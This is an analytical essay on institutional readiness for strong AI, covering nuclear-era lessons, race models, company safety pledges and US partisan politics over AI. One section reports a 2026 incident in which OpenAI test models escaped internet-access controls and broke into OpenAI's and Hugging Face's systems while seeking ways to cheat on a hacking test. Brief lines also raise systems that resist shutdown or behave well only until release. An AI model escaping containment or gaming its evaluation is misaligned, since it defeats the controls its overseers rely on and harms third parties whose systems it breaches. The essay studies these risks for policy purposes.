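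The organ-donation example now looks weaker than it did. Wales introduced an opt-out system in 2015, and England and the Netherlands followed in 2020, so countries do copy each other, if slowly. Researchers also dispute how much the change raises donations by itself, so the delay was partly caution about an uncertain reform rather than foolishness. Inferring too much from everyday failures is also risky, since governments sometimes neglect small problems and work hard on frightening ones.

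Muehlhauser asked whether competence keeps up with capability, since the need to control a dangerous new power might make people better at controlling it. A pessimist in 1950 might have predicted a nuclear war within fifty years, but humanity avoided one. If society could handle AI as it handled CFCs, he added, there might be more urgent things to work on. If not, he thought people should start earlier and spend more on AI safety than on problems they are better at solving, just as a basketball player who is 5 feet 3 inches tall has to train harder than a tall one. At the time, he counted fewer than five full-time researchers working on the kind of AI safety he had in mind.

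The United States and the Soviet Union got better at handling nuclear weapons, but these improvements came after they had enough bombs to devastate each other. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with locks that prevented unauthorised use, and after the Cuban Missile Crisis the two countries set up a direct communications link. If people learn to handle a dangerous technology only after living with it for fifteen years or more, that learning will help with strong AI only if humanity can survive the early years.

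### How much was luck

Luck may explain part of the nuclear record. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov reportedly opposed firing his submarine's nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty when Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Nielsen writes that on these two occasions a single person stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. That is probably too strong, because the submarine story depends heavily on later recollections and Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alarm too. Still, safety should not depend on which officer is on duty, and in 1983 it may have, two decades after the reforms that followed the Cuban crisis.

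A simple calculation shows how little a clean record proves. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without one is

(1 − *p*)⁸¹.

If *p* is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years is about 92 percent. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance is still about 44 percent. A tenfold difference in yearly risk therefore makes 81 years without nuclear war only about twice as likely. The difference is much larger over the thousand years that Nielsen asks about. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is about 37 percent at the lower risk and about 1 in 23,000 at the higher one.

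Survival may be even weaker evidence than this, because if a disaster would kill everybody, anyone who examines the record will find that it hasn't happened yet, however likely it was. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this. The correction matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave some people alive, than for a disaster with strong AI that left no survivors. The same caution applies to accounts of how competence averted past dangers, because nobody can compare them with a world that did not escape.

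Treaties, locks and inspections may have greatly reduced the yearly risk of nuclear disaster. But the nuclear case supports a weaker claim than optimists sometimes make, which is that institutions improved a bad situation and avoiding disaster also depended on luck where they fell short.

### Whether incidents speed things up

A visible accident can shorten the observational lag because it shows that the harm is possible. OpenAI had such an accident in July 2026, while testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were mainly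 looking for ways to cheat on the test. Early reports emphasised OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company's fuller account attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16, without naming OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", connected it to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. An OpenAI team had seen related warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Even inside the company that built the models, observational lag lasted about eight weeks.

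American lawmakers reacted within days. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, according to Lieu's office. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that developers would also have to build and maintain a way to shut down their systems. Six other House members, from both parties, proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. In September, another bipartisan pair introduced a bill directing a federal standards agency to write guidelines for securing AI agents, though Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described Washington as slow to respond. Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence,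 according to IAPP, a privacy and AI governance association.

The Kill Switch Act was introduced quickly, but TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that it might not cover the event that helped inspire it. The published draft would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and would fine them up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, but it generally excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Legislators could amend the bill to fix this. By Liu's test, though, introducing a bill does not end the lag, and party conflict over AI law could lengthen it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

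The EU could act without a new law, because its powers over frontier developers took effect twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to say how many safety incidents had happened, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. The new powers shortened the institutional lag but had not yet reduced the observational lag much. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to Gao.

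Earlier disasters also sped up work that was already under way. In 1961 the American senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to tighten drug regulation, but it stalled. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, and Congress passed a stronger version of the bill within three months. Diplomats had already been negotiating for years when scientists reported the ozone hole, and they signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. Castle Bravo was just as shocking, but the shock alone was not enough to end nuclear testing because neither superpower was ready to give it up.

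People learn from an incident only if it is small enough to survive and clear enough to understand. The Hugging Face intrusion was both, which can fairly be called lucky. More capable systems might hide their failures better, or their first failure might be irreversible. Nielsen therefore wants people to develop ambitious safety proposals now, including ones that look unrealistic, because a disaster in the next decade or two could suddenly make them realistic. The House bills of 2026 may be useful in this way even if they fail, as Kefauver's stalled bill was when the news about thalidomide broke.

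## Why competition can defeat good intentions

When laws come late, safety depends on the choices of companies and governments, and some are more careful than others. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that responsible actors do not make up for irresponsible ones. The main reason to believe this is competition, because a careful company may lose its place to a careless one.

### Hockey helmets

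In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, who played ice hockey for the Boston Bruins. Very few professionals wore helmets then. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quoted Newsweek's account of why they refused. Some were vain, some feared ridicule from opponents, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet in secret ballots players almost always favoured making helmets compulsory, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005).

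The players were not being inconsistent. Suppose a bareheaded player sees and hears slightly better. Anyone who takes off his helmet gains an edge over those who keep theirs on, but once everybody has done it, nobody has an edge and all risk a fractured skull. Economists call this a positional externality, a harm that people impose on others by improving their own relative position. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) uses the idea to explain arms races in spending, in which people buy more to keep up with each other. Similarly, an AI company that skips three months of safety tests gains three months on its rivals, but it loses that lead once they skip theirs too.

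Hockey players did eventually adopt helmets. The National Hockey League made them compulsory for new players in 1979, when many players already wore them by choice. Wise and Scott's *The Puck Stops Here* models the change as a product of both league policy and players' influence on each other. A norm of caution can therefore spread without a rule, though in hockey it spread slowly.

### The race model

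*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

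A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. How much skill matters is measured by µ, and when µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

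*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

The table gives the risk when µ is 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for three states of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
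|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger here. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the teams are. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners because it has little hope of winning otherwise. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a narrow lead means poor safety. Real developers know a good deal about each other's capabilities because public benchmarks rank their models every few weeks.

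Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same motives, but their equations also allow a direct test of the fourth premise. Suppose one of the two bitter rivals who know nobody's capability promises to take full precautions and always does. If the other keeps its safety at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls from 50 to just 44 percent. But if the other team believes the promise, it raises its own safety to about 0.82, because it can now win most races with more precautions, and the risk falls to 12 percent. With five teams, the careful team almost never wins, the other four go on racing, and the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 percent.

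The model assumes one race, one winner and teams that know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are, so these percentages are not forecasts. It also treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful. That is true of everyday reliability, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well only until its makers release it.

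### When the least cautious actor decides

Good intentions can fail even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered actors who all want only the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Some people overestimate the harm and others underestimate it, and only one person who underestimates it has to act.

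For example, suppose it would be harmful to publish a certain AI model, and that each of ten companies able to build one has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

The other nine can't undo the mistake, because others may have copied the model by then. Schubert (2022) lists more familiar cases, including the introduction of rabbits to Australia, and suggests that groups avoid the curse by deliberating first, deciding together or deferring to one another.

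Deferring to others can cause harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that people often invoke the unilateralist's curse to stop someone else from acting. An employee who reveals that managers ignored a safety warning also acts alone, and a norm of waiting for general agreement would keep that employee quiet. The curse is therefore a better argument against irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous model, than against independent action in general.

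### What developers promised

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy unilaterally committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results did not persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, since protection against the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies. These reasons only partly concern competition, but it is central to the explanation in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),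 the version in force since July. Anthropic argued there that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is almost exactly the fourth premise, though Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen.

The company still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model. It also promises to delay to catch up on safety if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. In a close race with a careless rival, where the danger is probably greatest, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The policy is voluntary, and the board can change it.

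The change also had a drawback that Anthropic tends to leave out of its reasoning. In the two-team example, a promise helped mostly by changing what the rival did, and it could do that only if the rival believed it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

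The same organisation led a public statement against Anthropic on November 18, the day before the company's stock market debut. Signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signers. They include Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, but also a co-founder of the rival company xAI and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The signers also say Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, which is unfair because the company published its reasons.

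Other developers' records are no more reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, so weak protection is not limited to one country. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that let customers build their own controls. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed bans on military use since 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

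Later that month the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on frontier models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. But the accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An accord among rivals at least avoids the weakness of a promise by one company, because each signer can expect the others to accept similar burdens. Whether they do will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

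### Restraint in practice

Some companies did hold back in late 2026. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, reported them to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. Both companies also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems to the first half of 2027.

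Two fierce competitors thus kept an impressive result partly secret and coordinated their announcement, which *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls a rare joint statement. But secrecy did not require either company to slow its AI development, and both rely on the internet, which an attacker could have damaged. The case shows that rivals can cooperate when restraint requires little sacrifice and their interests coincide. Secrecy can also protect people only temporarily. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, others probably will too, and the unilateralist's curse will apply to them.

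Before the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the files that let anybody run and modify the model, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still far better at hacking, and users may be able to train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot was under strong competitive pressure and still accepted a worse result on a test that rivals could use against it, but it did not commit to doing the same next time.

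Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice on November 30, when it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to training, whereas *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to release. The difference matters because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to making them safer.

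Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap is a rough sign of how much caution the company thinks it can exercise while its rivals are free not to wait.

### What governments promised

Governments also fear falling behind, and no higher authority can make them keep their word. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November, the results were vaguer. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under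 human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that neither side put this in a written statement.

The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore the firmest results. Neither limits what either country may build, but both could still help. In the table above, when two teams know each other's strength, halving their enmity reduces the risk from 67 to 42 percent. The incident channel might reduce enmity by building trust, without telling either side much about how far ahead the other is. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), welcomed the channel, but he also wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China. China is unlikely to regard those controls as friendly.

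On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a signer that took the promise seriously would have to worry about competition from all four.

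Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His request isn't binding, and his term ends on December 31, 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. A year would also be very fast compared with the time the nuclear test ban took. Even if diplomats meet the deadline, the framework would bind only the states that chose to join.

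### Whether safety can pay

Companies can be careful and still compete, as the safety record of airlines shows. Amodei believes that AI companies can have a "Race to the Top", in which one developer shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure then makes others copy it. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

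There is some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks. The November delay did not drive down Anthropic's share price either. It rose about 7 percent when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react if a rival took the lead.

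Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by staying at the front, Anthropic draws other companies toward better safety practices but also toward superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, the safety gains don't justify the push toward superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, and that a company can draw others toward better practices to some extent without being in front.

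Customers' influence is limited in the way Nielsen described, because markets protect too little against harm that appears slowly or falls on strangers. A bank would soon drop an AI system that invented account balances, but it cannot tell whether the same system would resist a shutdown.

Liability should help with harm to strangers, because it makes companies pay for it. By November 2026, AI companies were facing lawsuits over losing control of their systems. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, and a bad enough accident might leave no court to hear the case. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price. Suppose a company of that size runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would do $15 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $150 billion, but even if the accident would wipe out the company, its owners' expected loss is only $15 billion. They would have no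 financial reason to spend $20 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $150 billion in expected damage.

Insurers could demand precautions before covering a developer, as they do with factories. But they have difficulty covering the largest risks, and they have no history of AI claims from which to set a price. When American companies began to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident, so Congress limited the operators' liability in 1957.

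Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that the law should preserve liability but that liability alone is not enough. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and limits on the speed of self-improvement. Like a helmet rule in hockey, these requirements would bind Anthropic's American competitors as well as Anthropic. Signers of the statement against Anthropic call its lobbying self-serving. It may be, but hockey players also voted for helmets out of self-interest. A better test is whether the rule would burden rivals more than Anthropic, as an expensive audit might if it applied to a small company.

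## How AI becomes a party-political issue

A rule that binds every American AI company usually has to pass Congress, where Democrats and Republicans disagree on almost everything. By 2026 AI was clearly a contested political issue, but partisan polarisation over it was much more limited. How polarised people were depended on whether they were thinking about AI companies, data centres or safety rules.

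### Four triggers

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how American state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022, before most of them had a party line to follow. It identifies four things that can divide legislators by party: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field they attach the issue to.

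A complaint that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions can win support from both parties, but when the complaint is that the algorithm discriminates by race, legislators tend to repeat old arguments about race. The choice of policy tool also matters, because a Republican who accepts a duty to notify customers may refuse to create a new regulator. When insurers testify against civil rights groups, legislators recognise a familiar dispute and take their usual sides, which is harder to do when the witnesses are academics. Anyone who proposes a law on police software also has to deal with existing disputes about policing.

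AI touches so many fields that a bill's sponsors can often choose which field to put their bill in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Political scientists use "subsystem" to mean a policy field, such as education or criminal justice, with its own regular participants and habits of argument.

In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. Sixty-five percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to oversee AI, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

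The partisan gap also depended heavily on how AI was used. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, against 18 percent of Republicans. For self-driving cars, which neither party had adopted as a cause, the figures were 28 and 31 percent. The survey had a response rate of about 2 percent and was answered before ChatGPT's release, so it is better evidence of which issues divide legislators than of how many hold each view today.

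One of the laws they studied shows all four triggers. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The original version would have required proof that the software was free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed. A spokesman for defence lawyers objected that the existing bail system was unfair to the poor, and that the bill would obstruct reform for the sake of "a theoretical potential problem". The bill narrowly got out of committee.

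Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then focused on the software's secrecy. Legislators dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased but kept the requirement to open its documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The testimony helped turn a bill about crime into one about government use of AI. The bill's strongest supporter was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, which would lose business if judges released more people without bail. Republicans could therefore support regulation and an established industry with the same vote, and the heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously.

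In Colorado, a 2021 bill on racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified. A year later, some Republicans who had opposed that bill supported limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, after six academics had spoken in favour.

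Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that became law, so they cannot say how often a party split stops a bill from passing. In Idaho the problem, the tool and the field all changed within a few weeks, so it is hard to tell which change won the votes. Still, their account gives some reason for hope about strong AI, because losing control of a machine is a new problem that neither party owns. But preventing it could take strict tools, such as mandatory audits or limits on development, and the legislators disagreed about strict tools.

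### Cues from party leaders

Few voters have time to study AI policy, so many judge a proposal by which party supports it, a signal political scientists call a party cue. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told them which party backed it. The students mostly followed their party, whichever plan they saw, and did not think its backing had influenced them.

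Climate change is the best-known case. In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of news coverage and argue that many Republicans were reacting against Democratic politicians, who featured prominently in climate stories. If so, well-meaning leaders can polarise an issue by championing it. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which 92 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans believed that climate change was happening.

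Opinion on climate change took about a decade to divide, but COVID-19 divided Americans within weeks. In mid-March 2020, as the first lockdowns began, the Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to the country's health. This is compatible with the evidence that adults rarely change their minds for good, because that evidence mostly concerns old subjects, such as abortion, on which people settled their views long ago. On a new subject many people have no settled view, and a cue from their party can supply one.

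A poll reported early in 2026 suggests that political cues already affect opinion on AI. According to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, 61 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 49 percent of Kamala Harris's voters supported a plan to build more data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. When the pollsters described the plan as a push by Trump to develop AI models, support among Harris voters fell to 28 percent. The new wording also mentioned AI, so Trump's name may not explain the whole drop.

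### How far voters have divided

The table compares the gap on climate change with several gaps on AI. The figure on the pace of AI comes from a September poll of 2,140 adults in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The figures on Trump and on safety come from *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in the same month. The figures on data centres come from two summer polls, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* and the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The second compares Harris voters with Trump voters.

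| Opinion, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 92% | 55% | 37 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose a data centre within three miles of home | 53% | 33% | 20 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |

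When pollsters ask about AI in connection with the president, Republicans and Democrats divide almost as sharply as they do over the climate. When pollsters ask about AI safety, the gap between the parties is not much larger than the poll's sampling error. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, while 77 percent approved of his performance overall, so many of his supporters had evidently not taken their opinion of AI from him.

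Party polarisation over AI is clearest in opinions of AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of a hundred well-known companies (Washington Times, 2026), OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. Anthropic, included for the first time, had a gap of only 1 point, even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. He did so after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. There is no earlier score to show whether this dispute changed Anthropic's reputation.

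The newspaper also writes that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies, which is an exaggeration. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans.

Democrats have not been avoiding AI. In a Gallup survey of workers, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used it frequently at work in early 2026 (Bloom and Makridis, *The Politics of AI*, 2026). The gap became statistically insignificant once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, and it reversed once they also accounted for occupation and industry. Democrats and Republicans with similar education and jobs thus use AI about equally often.

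Education and occupation could not explain everything, though. Beliefs about AI may have begun to differ by party even where behaviour does not. Democrats' and Republicans' views on whether AI threatened their own jobs were statistically indistinguishable through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by the first quarter of 2026. In the Axios Harris poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers or pay.

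Opinion of data centres has changed fastest. According to btw.media, a trade news site, opposition to one within three miles of home rose among Harris voters from 33 percent in January 2026 to 53 percent in July. Support among Trump voters fell from 45 to 34 percent. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) calls this growing polarisation. But both parties moved in the same direction, though at different speeds. On climate, Republicans stood still or moved away as Democrats became more worried. Most Americans in either party also want data centres to pay for upgrades to the electricity grid, so a compromise should be possible.

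Support for AI safety rules is very broad. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of adults favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. If 30 percent of adults are Republicans, then less than a third of the party opposed the standards, even if every opponent was a Republican. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also describes strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests.

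Agreement between the parties weakens when China comes up. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a September poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the United States should accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. The parties mostly agree when the problem is defined as a machine escaping control, but less when it is defined as a rival developing strong AI first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a matching difference in priorities, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition and Democrats to the environment.

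Neither party has yet established itself as the one voters trust more on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42 percent of registered voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 29 percent trusted Republicans more. But Republicans had a small edge in another September poll, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). In the poll that Labow describes, Democrats led by only 23 to 21 percent, and 39 percent of adults trusted neither party. The wording probably explains part of the disagreement, since Quinnipiac did not offer voters the answer that the parties were no different and recorded it only if they volunteered it. Either party can still win a reputation for handling AI well, so both have a reason to try.

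### Other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner and comes mostly from politicians rather than voters, but it suggests that a party split is not inevitable. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the main groups of left and right both supported it.

A change of government need not reverse a country's position on AI. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government that replaced it kept the organisation. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security.

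Americans' trust in AI regulation seems to depend partly on who is in power. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Democrats usually favor regulation more than Republicans do, so their lower trust probably reflects their view of the Trump administration rather than of regulation in general.

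### What changed in Washington

The clearest case of party conflict shaping AI policy is the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden signed the order in October 2023, and it required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they called dangerous and said imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

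The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to test advanced models. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. But it kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still had to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so its work on the worst risks changed less than its name did. Party politics influenced the language, but Britain's Labour government had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, perhaps partly to please the new American administration.

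In the same February, governments met in Paris for a summit on AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told them he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, a remark that Jacobson and colleagues quote as a sign of the shift in American policy. But before Trump won the election, the French hosts had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title and planned a broad programme on jobs, investment and public services. President Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. Economic ambition would have changed the summit's emphasis even without Vance, though a different American government might have defended the original focus on safety.

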